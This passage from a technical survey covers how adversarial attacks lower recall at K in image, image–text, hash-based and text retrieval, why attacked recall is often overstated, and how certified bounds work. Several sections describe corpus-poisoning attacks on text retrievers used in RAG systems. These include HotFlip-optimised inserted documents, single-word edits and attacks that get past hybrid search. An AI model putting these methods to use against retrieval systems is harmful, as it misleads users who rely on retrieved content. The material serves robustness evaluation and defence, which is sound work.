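The middle row separates the effect of the training images from the effect of training on attacked images. The new models learned from a different and larger set of images, which explains much of the rise in recall without an attack but almost none of the robustness, since the model with ordinary training still fails on nearly every attacked query. The robustness came from training on attacked images, here with a budget of 4/255. On a harder set of queries that combined edits with blur, cropping and similar distortions, the robust model's recall at 1 was 86.7% before the attack and 69.7% after it.

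The loss contains no wrong candidates, so it isn't tied to recall at any particular K. It pushes the query away from the right answer, possibly into an empty region where the right answer is still the nearest item. This hardly mattered for the two undefended models, because the attack worked anyway. The robust model's 85.1% is its recall under an attack that wasn't designed to raise the rank of any wrong image.

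Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues also saved every attacked image as a JPEG file before testing it. Many evaluations skip this step and keep pixel values that no ordinary image file can store. At 2/255, for example, the CIFAR10 attack above moves each pixel by a fifth of one level on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Saving the file rounds such changes and can weaken the attack, but it ensures that the tested image is one an attacker could upload.

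They also tested larger budgets, on an easier set with only 500 distracting images. The same robust model's recall at 1 was 98.4% without an attack, 50.6% at 16/255 and 9.8% at 32/255. Reporting recall only at 8/255 would not show how quickly it falls at larger budgets.

### Attacked recall for image–text models

Current work applies the same method to models that search images by text and texts by image. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) tests CLIP and two similar models, CoCa and SigLIP. It compares the original models with versions fine-tuned on attacked images, including versions trained with the paper's own method, TRAG. TRAG limits how far the image embeddings drift from the original model's, most strictly in the directions in which text embeddings tend to vary.

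The attack changes the images by up to 2/255, using 20 PGD steps of 1/255 to lower the cosine similarity between an image and its caption. The table shows recall on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photos, when the model is given an image and searches for its captions.

| Model | Recall at 1, no attack | Recall at 1, attacked | Recall at 10, no attack | Recall at 10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
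| CLIP, original | 82.6% | 0.3% | 99.1% | 1.4% |
| CLIP, TRAG | 81.1% | 58.7% | 97.2% | 88.7% |
| CoCa, original | 89.1% | 6.9% | 99.9% | 19.7% |
| CoCa, TRAG | 87.0% | 67.4% | 99.2% | 92.1% |
| SigLIP, original | 88.3% | 1.0% | 99.2% | 4.0% |
| SigLIP, TRAG | 84.2% | 62.1% | 98.4% | 87.8% |

For the original CLIP, changing each pixel by two brightness levels removes nearly every correct caption even from the top ten results. The fine-tuned version loses 22 points of recall at K = 1 but fewer than 9 at K = 10. It may be more robust at K = 10, or the attack may be poorly suited to K = 10 because its loss pushes the image away from the correct caption without pulling it towards ten wrong ones. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

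In the other direction, a text is the query and the attacked images are the candidates, so the same perturbations form a candidate attack. Recall at 1 falls from 62.1% to 0.2% for the original CLIP and from 65.8% to 46.7% for the TRAG version. The loss is designed only to demote correct images, by lowering each image's similarity to its own caption. If a wrong image rises for some query, that is a side effect. An attacker targeting one query would also make wrong images more similar to it.

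Cui and colleagues also ran attacks that change the text, but for these they report only the average of recall at 1 and recall at 10, so the two values can't be separated. For the TRAG version of CLIP, searching captions by image, that average is 89.2% without an attack and 73.7% under the image attack. It is 54.2% under BERT-Attack, which replaces words, and 35.4% under Sep-Attack, which alters image and text separately. Under Co-Attack, which coordinates its changes to image and text, the average is 61.8%, higher than when only the words change. If the budgets match, the worst change to both inputs is at least as harmful as the worst change to one, so Co-Attack did not find the most harmful change.

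### AutoAttack and multimodal encoders

In their classification tests, Cui and colleagues used two attacks from AutoAttack, the standard set for classifiers. The full set has four parts:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It raises the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the right class.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on the gap between the score of the right class and the best wrong score. It divides this gap by the spread of the top scores, so that rescaling all the scores has no effect.
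- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.
- Square changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the model's scores, not its gradients.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

AutoAttack takes as input one score per class. A retrieval model has no classes, but an evaluator can treat each candidate as a class and use its similarity to the query as the score. If every query has one right answer, a successful attack is the same as a miss at K = 1. AutoAttack has no setting for larger K or for queries with several right answers.

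Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, used AutoAttack on encoders that place images, video, audio and other inputs in one embedding space. In zero-shot classification, the encoder embeds an input and picks the nearest of a fixed set of class embeddings, which works like retrieval at K = 1 from a candidate set with one item per class. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

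| Encoder | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBind | 82.9% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageBind | 73.1% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| LanguageBind | 75.4% | 7.0% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

Most of the damage occurs at the smallest budget, so evaluators who want to compare undefended encoders need budgets below 2/255. The paper also has a table of "recall" under attack, but it reports the share of each class's inputs that the model labels correctly, averaged over classes, rather than recall at K.

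Liao and colleagues then trained small extra networks on top of UniBind to make it more robust, but some of the scores can't be worst-case figures. On thermal images, one version scores 74.5% without an attack, 93.0% at 2/255, 97.6% at 4/255 and 98.6% at 8/255. Worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget includes every change a smaller one allows. They generated the training attacks in advance. If they also generated the test attacks in advance against the original encoder, those attacks would not have targeted the defended model, which would explain the pattern. An evaluator who sees recall rise with the budget should check the attack before reporting a robustness gain.

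### Hash codes

Some retrieval systems replace the embedding with a short string of bits called a hash code, which takes less storage and is faster to compare. The distance between two codes is the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which they differ. *DRFGD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studied attacks on 32-bit codes for searches between images and text.

Bits bring back the problem of the missing gradient, because a small change to an image usually flips none of them. The attack loss in *DRFGD* therefore works on the network's output before it is rounded to bits:

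L = log(1 + the sum over relevant items P of exp((S_P − S_N)/τ))

S_P is the attacked input's similarity to the relevant item P, measured as a negative Hamming distance. S_N is its average similarity to the irrelevant items, and the constant τ is 0.05. The loss is large when relevant items are closer than the average irrelevant one. Minimising it pushes the input away from relevant items and towards irrelevant ones in general, but the loss has no term for the K-th place in the ranking.

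PGD takes 20 steps, with a budget of 8/255 for images and 0.05 for text. The text budget limits changes to a vector that represents the text, and an altered vector may not match any real sentence.

Yu and colleagues use these examples to train their defence and test it with two other attacks. EQB2A learns from the system's search results, without access to the model, and alters only images. TA-DCH is designed to make the system return items from a class the attacker chose. For one hashing model on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photos, the defence raises the score for finding text by image under EQB2A from 37.7% to 58.1%. The defended model scores 72.6% without an attack.

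These scores are mean average precision (MAP), which depends on the positions of all relevant items. For the kettle query, the relevant images rank second and fifth. Precision is 1/2 at second place and 2/5 at fifth, so the average precision is 0.45. If an attack pushes the side view from fifth to sixth, average precision falls to 0.42, but recall at 3 doesn't change. Converting an attacked MAP into robust recall at K requires the rankings.

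Computing recall at K for hash codes also requires a rule for ties. Two 32-bit codes can differ in 0 to 32 places, so there are only 33 possible distances. In a gallery of thousands, many candidates are at the same distance from the query, and whether a relevant item falls within the first K can depend on the order in which the software lists tied candidates.

### Text encoders

PGD can't perturb words directly because it makes small numerical changes to its input, and words are discrete. HotFlip, a common alternative, uses gradients to estimate how much each possible word replacement would change the loss, then tests the most promising ones and keeps the best.

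Li and colleagues used HotFlip for the insertion attacks in their 2026 study of text retrievers built on large language models. They grouped training queries into clusters of similar meaning and optimised one 50-token document against each cluster. They also inserted documents optimised against one model into the other models' corpora, to test whether the attack works without access to the target model.

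One document per cluster can cover many queries but takes only one place in each ranking, so this kind of attack can put a harmful document in front of many users while barely changing recall at 10. Full access to the model favours the attacker, and Li and colleagues describe it as the worst-case upper bound on the attack's effectiveness. But HotFlip tries only a tiny share of the possible documents, so it may miss a more effective one.

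*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) attacks three text encoders, Contriever, BGE and GTE, on 14 public datasets. It reports recall at K and "malicious occupancy", the share of the first K places that the attacker's items take. With K = 10, a query still counts as a hit if the attacker's items take nine places (90% occupancy) and the tenth item is relevant. Because exact search is slow, the evaluation samples 3,000 queries per run.

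Papers on attacks that modify existing documents often report a success rate instead of recall. *One Word is Enough* (2026) changes documents by a single word, keeps them more than 97% similar to the original and reports success rates of around 50%. Success here means a change in a document's rank. Moving a document from 60th to 40th place does not affect recall at 10, so a 50% success rate could mean a large fall in recall or none. The paper finds that documents in the middle of the ranking are the most vulnerable.

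The choice of K affects the attack as well as the score. According to *SentAttack* (2026), most attacks on text retrievers assume the attacker can see a large pool of results, such as the top 100 or 1,000, while deployed RAG systems retrieve far fewer. *SentAttack* starts from ten results and gathers more through repeated searches. It performs about as well as a variant that gets the large pool at once, so hiding all but the first ten results would offer little protection against it.

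## Why the attacked figure is usually too high

A successful attack proves that a query isn't robust, but a failed one may only mean that the search missed a damaging change. Empirical robust recall counts every failed attack as a hit, so a weak search makes it too high. An attack that exceeds its budget can make the figure too low, but evaluators can rule that out by checking the size of every perturbation.

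The figure alone doesn't show how large the error is, but most of the usual causes leave signs in the attack's logs or in how recall varies between runs.

### A search that stops too early

In *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023) tracked how an attack on image hashing models improved with more PGD steps. The gains levelled off after about 20 steps against an undefended model, but continued to about 50 against a model trained on attacked images. On one photo collection, going from 20 steps to 100 lowered the undefended model's mean average precision from 16.2% to 15.2%, and the defended model's from 37.6% to 33.8%. An evaluator who attacked both models with only 20 steps would have overstated the benefit of the defence by almost three points.

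If the score is still falling when the search ends, the search was too short. The remedy is to add steps, and restarts from random points in the budget, until the score stops falling, because no fixed number of steps is enough for every model.

In text attacks, each step usually edits a word or a few characters, so a limit on steps also limits the perturbation. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) allows up to 512 steps, tries 256 candidate texts at each one, and warns that robustness can look misleadingly strong when the attack is more tightly limited. In one example, the attacks edit a passage about trees until a retriever ranks it first for a question about whether caffeine is a narcotic. This takes 40 edits when gradients guide the word swaps, 113 when a language model proposes them, and 407 when the attack only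 scrambles characters and words. With a cap of 100 edits, two of the three attacks would have failed.

Training against such scrambling can slow an attack without stopping it. For one ranking model, light training raised the average number of edits from 63 to 107, but the attack's success rate fell only from 99.7% to 97.6%. A test with a cap of 60 edits would probably have shown a much larger improvement.

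The search algorithm matters as well as the number of steps. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) introduced a method for writing documents to insert into a corpus, and found that it beat earlier methods across nine retrievers. Figures from the older HotFlip method may therefore be too high. In Li and colleagues' study of text retrievers, HotFlip never got a document into the top 20 for the GTE model on any of three datasets. GTE may be that robust, or HotFlip may be bad at attacking it. Trying a second search method would help show which.

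### A loss aimed at the wrong goal

Suppose K is 10 and a query's five relevant items rank first to fifth. An attack lifts one wrong item from far down the ranking to first place. The attack has fully succeeded, but the relevant items now rank second to sixth, so recall at 10 is still 1. The table shows how recall at 10 changes as the attack lifts more wrong items from below tenth place to the top.

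| Wrong items lifted to the top | Ranks of the relevant items | Relevant items in the first ten | Result at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 5 | 5 | hit |
| 1 | 2 to 6 | 5 | hit |
| 5 | 6 to 10 | 5 | hit |
| 9 | 10 to 14 | 1 | hit |
| 10 | 11 to 15 | 0 | miss |

Even the fraction version of recall doesn't change until the attack has lifted six items.

The query attack in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval* has this problem at K = 10, because it promotes only one random wrong image per query. The paper's empirical figures for larger K therefore measure recall under a one-target attack, and the true robust recall could be much lower. Evaluators can detect the problem by recording how often the target reaches first place. If it usually does but recall at K barely falls, the attack has the wrong goal.

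A better choice is the loss L_K, which targets recall at K directly. It is the distance to the K-th nearest wrong candidate minus the distance to the nearest relevant one. The attack has to look up both candidates again at every step. Otherwise, it may push away the relevant item that was nearest at the start while another relevant item takes its place.

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) uses the K = 1 form of this loss. The models locate a camera by matching its photo to a database of photos with known locations. The attack moves the query until the nearest wrong photo is closer than every right one.

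The attack deliberately uses the plain difference between the query's distances to the nearest relevant photo and the nearest wrong one, because a hinge loss can leave it with no gradient to follow. Suppose those distances are 0.40 and 0.60. A hinge loss with a margin of 0.1 is max(0, 0.1 + 0.40 − 0.60), which is zero, so the attack leaves the query unchanged and the evaluator records a robust hit. This happens to the queries the model is most confident about, which make up most of the hits in a good model.

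Kira and colleagues compare the query only with the five wrong photos that were nearest before the attack. Five are enough at K = 1, but at K = 10 the attack needs at least ten, and preferably many more in case the query moves towards a different group of images. L_K also depends on only one wrong candidate at a time, and pulling that one closer may push others away. Evaluators could run a version that pulls in the K nearest wrong candidates at once, or aim at several wrong classes in turn.

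Wang and colleagues show how much a better loss can change the score of a defended model. An older attack, HAG, only pushes an image's hash code away from its original code. Another, SDHA, pushes it away from the codes of relevant images. Wang and colleagues' attack, PgA, works out which value of each bit best matches the relevant images and differs from the irrelevant ones, then tries to give the attacked image the opposite value. The table shows mean average precision for a 32-bit model trained on attacked images.

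| Attack | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| HAG | 45.6% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| SDHA | 40.7% | 47.2% | 27.8% |
| PgA | 33.8% | 42.2% | 21.4% |

PgA used 100 steps where HAG used 2,000, so its advantage doesn't come from a longer search. On another defended model the difference was far larger, with a score of 46.3% under SDHA and 21.7% under PgA. Recall at K would be subject to the same error, although these scores don't measure it. Few researchers seem to have re-tested published robust recall figures with stronger attacks, even in 2025 and 2026, so nobody knows how many are too high.

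### Gradients that lead nowhere

Some models give a gradient attack little useful information even when damaging changes exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) named this problem "obfuscated gradients" and made it well known among researchers who study classifiers.

Hashing is a simple example, because rounding the outputs to bits removes the gradient. Wang and colleagues attack a smooth version that replaces the rounding with the tanh function. Tanh is almost flat when its output is close to 1 or −1, so bits with outputs near those values can still be hard to flip. Their attack, PgA, therefore gives more weight to bits it hasn't flipped and ignores those it has flipped by a safe margin.

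Compressed indexes can cause the same problem. Many large systems store a short code for each item and use it to look up an approximate embedding. A small change to a stored image may leave its code unchanged, which gives a candidate attack no gradient to follow. Many systems leave the query's embedding uncompressed, so a query attack still has a gradient. Evaluators can attack the uncompressed embeddings and then compute recall with the real index.

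Random defences hide gradients differently. If a model adds fresh noise to every input, each gradient is correct for only one draw of the noise, and the gradient for the next draw may point in another direction. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws at every step. Attacks on smoothed models such as RetrievalGuard also need this averaging, because the model's embedding is an average over noisy copies of the input.

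A loss that combines two distances can also weaken the attack. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes classifiers for which one term of the loss dominates the gradient and pushes the search in a poor direction. L_K has two terms, so the same could happen in retrieval. For example, the attack might use its whole budget moving away from the relevant item without getting closer to any wrong one. Running the attack with each distance alone, as well as with both, is an easy precaution.

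### Methods carried over from classification

An attack on a classifier changes a single input, but a retrieval model is usually trained on three at a time: a query, a relevant item and a wrong item. *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2023) argues that earlier defences copied the classification method by perturbing all three at once, and that this made the training attacks too weak.

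Their argument uses hardness, the distance from the query to the relevant item minus the distance from the query to the wrong item. Suppose the three embeddings lie on a line with the query in the middle. Moving the query by δ towards the wrong item raises hardness by 2δ. Moving the relevant item away from the query and the wrong item towards it, by δ each, also raises hardness by 2δ, so moving all three raises it by 4δ. An attack with a fixed target hardness therefore moves each embedding only half as far when it changes all three, and the model never learns to handle larger shifts.

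Tian and colleagues' method, CA-TRIDE, alternates between attacking the query and attacking the other two items. The table compares it with an earlier method, hardness manipulation (HM), under the same attack, ES:R, on photos of birds (CUB), cars (CARS) and products (SOP).

| Dataset | HM, recall at 1, no attack | HM, attacked | CA-TRIDE, recall at 1, no attack | CA-TRIDE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
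| CUB | 34.9% | 17.9% | 34.9% | 21.6% |
| CARS | 60.2% | 30.3% | 60.7% | 39.1% |
| SOP | 46.8% | 39.1% | 48.3% | 43.2% |

CA-TRIDE gained 4 to 9 points under attack without lowering ordinary recall, and used half as many PGD steps in training. This is evidence that the earlier training attacks were weak. It doesn't show that any published recall was too high, because those attacks were used to train the models, not to test them.

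CA-TRIDE's gain may come more from a component that concentrates on the items nearest the query than from alternating the attacks so that only one side is perturbed at a time. Without that component, its overall robustness score on CUB falls from 51.6 to 39.3, below HM's 47.2.

The same paper also tests a weak evaluation attack, GTM, which pushes the query towards its single nearest wrong image. GTM lowers an undefended model's recall at 1 on CUB from 58.9% to 14.1%, while ES:R and another attack, LTM, lower it to 0.0%. Trying an attack on an undefended model is a useful check before testing a defence, because an attack that can't break that model completely is unlikely to give a good estimate of a stronger model's robust recall.

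### Attacks that ignore the defence

A defence that stops a known attack may still fail against an attacker who knows about the defence. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested a hybrid system that combines embedding search with keyword search. Inserted documents optimised against the embeddings alone succeeded 38% of the time on a system with only embedding search and never on the hybrid, so an evaluator who used only this attack would have reported a perfect defence. When the attack targeted both kinds of search together, it succeeded against the hybrid in 20% to 44% of cases.

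Evaluations without access to the model can be just as misleading. Li and colleagues inserted 50 documents into corpora of millions and counted the queries for which at least one of the 50 reached the top 20. When the target was the retriever Contriever, documents optimised directly against it succeeded on 89% to 99% of queries, while documents optimised against other retrievers succeeded on fewer than 1%. Li and colleagues also warn that attacking a poor imitation of the target can greatly underestimate how vulnerable the target is.

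Recall may fall by less than these success rates suggest, but the gap between the two attacks is so large that a low success rate for borrowed documents is almost no evidence about the worst case. Evaluators should optimise the attack against the complete system, including any filter, noise or second search method.

### Attacks on one side only

A recall figure measured under query attacks can be accurate for those attacks but still too high for the system it describes. Kira and colleagues assume a read-only database, which makes sense for a robot with its own map but not for a shopping site where sellers upload the pictures.

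Suppose a relevant picture is 0.08 closer to the query than the nearest wrong one. The best change to the query reduces that gap by 0.05, and so does the best change to the wrong picture, so neither attack succeeds alone. If the two effects add up, the attacks together reduce the gap by 0.10, which is enough to cause a miss.

Robustness to attacks on queries doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks on candidates, or the reverse. Tian and colleagues trained one version of their model only on attacked queries and another only on attacked candidates. They scored resistance on a scale where 100 means the attack failed completely. Against LTM, which attacks the query, the query-trained version scored 61.1 and the candidate-trained version 47.6. Against an attack that promotes a candidate, the candidate-trained version did better, scoring 34.2 against 27.4. If an attacker can alter both queries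 and candidates, the evaluation should include attacks on each separately and on both together.

### Checks before reporting a figure

Kira and colleagues fine-tuned a place-recognition model to resist attacks and ran several checks on it. On street photos from the MSLS dataset, its recall at 1 was 59.4% without an attack, 38.0% at an attack budget of 2/255 and 14.8% at 4/255. Before fine-tuning, the model's recall at 1 was 0.0% at a budget of 1/255.

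**More attack steps should not raise recall.** Neither increasing the number of steps from 100 to 500 nor adding restarts changed recall on MSLS. On all four test sets, a simpler 20-step attack came within 0.4 points of the 100-step one. If recall rises with more steps, the attack is probably discarding successes by keeping only its last attempt. Evaluators can check the ranking after every step and record a miss as soon as one appears.

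**Larger budgets must not raise recall either, and a very large one should drive it towards zero.** In Kira and colleagues' tests, recall never rose with the budget and was 0.0% at about 32/255. At K = 1, an attacker with no limit could reduce recall to zero by submitting a copy of a wrong image. At larger K, zero may be impossible, because for some queries no point in the embedding space is closer to K wrong items than to any relevant one. To see how far recall can fall, evaluators can submit stored wrong images in place of the query and check whether any pushes all the relevant items out of the top K. A large-budget attack should do at least as well.

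**Attacks with less information shouldn't do better.** If an attack that can't use gradients beats one that can, the gradients are probably misleading. Kira and colleagues haven't ruled this out, because they didn't test their defended models with gradient-free or transferred attacks. All the attacks in their checks also use the same loss, so agreement between the attacks shows that the search has converged but not that the loss is a good one.

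A model can pass checks like these and still be weaker than it looks. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined a classifier defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence showed none of the five usual warning signs, yet it was vulnerable to an attack that averaged gradients over the noise. *Imbalanced Gradients* found something similar for a defence without this kind of randomness. A one-step attack succeeded on 27% of images, PGD on 40%, a gradient-free attack on 38% and an unlimited attack on 100%. This is the pattern expected from a model without obfuscated gradients, but one term of the loss was still misdirecting the attack.

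Each query should be scored by its worst result over all attacks. The recall at 1 results on CARS show why a single attack isn't enough.

| Attack | HM | CA-TRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| ES:R | 30.3% | 39.1% |
| LTM | 36.7% | 40.6% |
| GTM | 46.0% | 36.9% |

HM scores nine points higher than CA-TRIDE under GTM alone, but its lowest figure under any attack is 30.3%, compared with 36.9% for CA-TRIDE. Scoring query by query can lower both figures further, because different attacks may break different queries. Averaging over attacks, as Tian and colleagues do for their overall scores, lets weak attacks raise a model's score. Their undefended CUB model gets an overall score of 3.5 out of 100 even though two of the attacks reduce its recall at 1 to zero.

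## Certifying recall from bounds on distances

Kakizaki and colleagues bound distances to cover every altered input within the budget without checking each one. For each candidate, their method computes an upper and a lower bound on its distance to the query under any allowed change. If a relevant candidate's upper bound is smaller than a wrong candidate's lower bound, no attack within the budget can reverse their order. The method is deterministic, so only rounding errors could make a certificate wrong.

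### From distances to ranks

For a query q, let lo(c) and hi(c) be the two bounds for candidate c:

lo(c) ≤ d(q + δ, c) ≤ hi(c) for every δ of size at most ε

*Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval* turns these bounds into a lemma about rank. Let |C| be the number of candidates, A the number of candidates x with hi(x) < lo(c), and B the number with hi(c) < lo(x). Then, for every δ within the budget:

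1 + A ≤ Rank(q + δ, c, C) ≤ |C| − B

The upper limit comes from the candidates x with hi(c) < lo(x). For any allowed δ, the altered query is at most hi(c) from c and at least lo(x) from each such x, so all B of these candidates are farther away than c. They don't count towards c's rank, so the rank is at most |C| − B. Similarly, each of the A candidates is always closer than c, so c ranks behind all of them, which gives the lower limit.

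Suppose that no allowed change to the original kettle photo can alter any distance by more than 0.05.

| Candidate | Distance | lo | hi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Kettle, front view | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Jug | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Watering can | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Kettle, side view | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Toaster | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

The front view is never more than 0.52 away. The watering can, the side view and the toaster are always farther than that, so B is 3 and the front view ranks third at worst. The query therefore has a certified hit at K = 3, but not at K = 2, because the jug could come as close as 0.50.

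For a candidate attack, the query stays fixed, and lo(c) and hi(c) bound the distance from q to an altered copy of c. The lemma and its proof are otherwise the same, but the upper limit on rank is tighter. An attacker who can alter every picture can push the front view out to 0.52 and pull the jug in to 0.50 at the same time, because they are separate files. If the distance bounds are exact, some attack pushes the candidate down to rank |C| − B.

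In a query attack, a single change to the photo affects all the distances at once. The change that brings the front view's distance to 0.52 might leave the jug's at 0.58. The lemma compares the worst case for one candidate with the worst case for another, even if no single change produces both. It can therefore fail to certify a robust query even when every distance bound is exact.

### The margin lemma

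RetrievalGuard, by Wu and colleagues, needs only a limit on how far the query's embedding can move. It defines the margin m as the distance from the query to the nearest wrong candidate minus the distance to the nearest relevant one. Its lemma states that a query that is a hit at K = 1 stays a hit if its embedding moves by less than m/2.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Let r be the nearest relevant candidate, w any wrong candidate and s the distance that the embedding moves. The distance to r grows by at most s, and the distance to w shrinks by at most s. Before the move, w was at least m farther away than r. Afterwards, it is at least m − 2s farther away. This gap is positive when s is below m/2, so no wrong candidate can take first place. Another relevant candidate might, but the query would still be a hit.

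Wu and colleagues prove the lemma only for K = 1. The extension to larger K follows from the same argument but is not in their paper. Let r be the nearest relevant candidate, and let m_K be the distance to the K-th nearest wrong candidate minus the distance to r. If the embedding moves by less than m_K/2, the K-th nearest wrong candidate and all those beyond it stay farther away than r. At most K − 1 wrong candidates can then be as close as r, which is too few to fill the first K places, so the query stays a hit.

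Suppose the nearest relevant item is at 0.50 and the wrong ones are at 0.62, 0.70 and 0.85.

| K | Distance to the K-th nearest wrong item | Margin | The hit survives any move below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.175 |

Raising K from 1 to 3 nearly triples the guaranteed distance. The margin m_K is also the loss L_K that an attack on recall at K should minimise, so an evaluator can compute it once per query and use it for both the attack and the proof.

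How far the embeddings can safely move depends on the margin and on what the attacker can alter. Suppose each altered item's embedding can move by up to s. If the attacker alters only the wrong candidates, s must be less than the full margin. If the attacker alters only the query, or all the candidates but not the query, s must be less than half the margin. If the attacker alters both the query and the candidates, each distance can change by up to 2s, so s must be less than a quarter of the margin. With a margin of 0.12, these limits are 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03.

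### From embeddings to pixels

The margin lemma limits movement in the embedding space, but the attacker's budget limits changes to pixels. A Lipschitz constant connects the two. An encoder has Lipschitz constant L if changing an image by an l2 distance of t never moves its embedding by more than L × t. The lemma then guarantees a hit for every change smaller than:

m_K / (2L)

With a margin of 0.12, the certified radius is 0.06 if L is 1 and 0.006 if L is 10. Even 0.06 is a small l2 perturbation for a photograph. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each value by only about 0.04 of a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

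Classifiers have a similar certificate. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives a radius from the Lipschitz constant and the gap between the two highest class scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that one advantage is being able to certify a radius for an input without running a separate verification algorithm.

Finding a small enough L is difficult. A network of linear layers and ReLU units has a finite Lipschitz constant, although Wu and colleagues write that deep networks are commonly known not to be Lipschitz continuous. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but for a deep network this product is usually far too large to prove anything useful. Designers can instead force each layer to have a small constant, for example by making its weights orthogonal. Wu and colleagues judged such networks hard to train and averaged the embedding over random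 noise instead.

Normalisation can also break the guarantee. Many retrieval models scale every embedding to length one, which magnifies movement when the original embedding is short. For example, if embeddings can be as short as 0.1 before scaling, scaling can make L ten times larger. The formula must therefore use the L of the embedding that the system ranks by.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) works directly from the budget, without a Lipschitz constant. It replaces each pixel value with a range, from the lowest to the highest value the attacker can choose, and computes the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. The last layer gives a range for each coordinate of the embedding.

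A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. For each input range, let m be the midpoint and r half the width. The ranges of the outputs are then:

highest = W m + |W| r + b

lowest = W m − |W| r + b

Here |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. An output is highest when inputs with positive weights are at the top of their ranges and inputs with negative weights are at the bottom. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1, a bias of 0.1, and inputs in the ranges 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.3. The midpoints give 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the half-widths give 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.6 and 1.2. A ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero. This never reverses the order of two values, so IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the range.

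In *CERTPHASH*, Yang, Liu and colleagues use interval bound propagation (IBP) to bound the output of a network with one unit per layer, weights of 2, 3 and 4, and a ReLU after each of the first two layers. The input lies between −1 and 2. The first layer gives a range of −2 to 4, which the ReLU cuts to 0 to 4. The second layer then gives 0 to 12 and the third 0 to 48. Multiplying the weights gives a Lipschitz constant of at most 24, so over an input range of width 3 the Lipschitz bound allows the output to vary by 72. The IBP range is only 48 wide because it accounts for the first ReLU setting negative values to zero.

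IBP loses precision when several units depend on the same input. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units each double it, and the next layer subtracts one result from the other. The true output is always zero, but IBP tracks only the range of each unit, 0.8 to 1.2, so it gives the difference a range of −0.4 to 0.4. Deep networks combine shared inputs like this at every layer, so the excess width accumulates.

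The formula printed in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses* starts each pixel with the range from x − ε to x + ε, even if part of that range lies outside the valid scale of 0 to 1. Cutting off the invalid part would keep the certificate sound and make it tighter. With ε = 0.1, the range for a black pixel would shrink from −0.1 to 0.1 down to 0 to 0.1, and most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are black.

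Propagating both ends of the ranges takes about as much computation as running the image through the network twice. With 1,000 candidates, certifying a query takes 1,003 runs for a query attack and 3,001 for a candidate attack. Most of these runs don't depend on the query, so an operator who stores the candidates' embeddings and ranges needs only three runs per new query for a query attack and one for a candidate attack.

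### From ranges to distances

The ranges from IBP form a box that contains the embedding of every altered version of the query. To find hi(c), we measure the gap between the candidate's value and the farther end of the range in each coordinate, then take the square root of the sum of the squared gaps. To find lo(c), we do the same with the nearer end, but set the gap to zero in any coordinate where the candidate's value lies inside the range.

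In a two-dimensional example, the embedding has a first coordinate between 0.1 and 0.3 and a second between 0.4 and 0.6. The relevant item is at (0.2, 0.5) and a wrong one is at (0.8, 0.5).

| Item | lo | hi |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, (0.2, 0.5) | 0 | √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141 |
| Wrong, (0.8, 0.5) | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | √(0.7² + 0.1²) = 0.707 |

The relevant item is at most 0.141 away and the wrong one is at least 0.5 away, so the relevant item provably ranks above the wrong one for every change within the budget.

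Real embeddings have many more coordinates, and the box's corners get farther from its centre as coordinates are added. The encoders in these experiments output 128 numbers. If each can vary by plus or minus 0.1, a candidate at the centre of the box could be up to 1.13 away instead of 0.141. The encoder may never produce an embedding near a corner, but hi(c) must include that case.

### Comparing two candidates directly

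The certificate for query attacks can be made tighter without running the network again. Neither RetrievalGuard nor *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses* uses this method, which follows from elementary geometry. Let z be the query's embedding, r the relevant candidate's and w a wrong candidate's. Then:

‖z − w‖² − ‖z − r‖² = 2 z · (r − w) + ‖w‖² − ‖r‖²

The relevant candidate r is closer than w whenever this difference is positive. The difference is linear in z, so it reaches its lowest value in a box when each coordinate is at whichever end of its range makes the difference smaller. If that lowest value is positive, r is closer than w for every z in the box.

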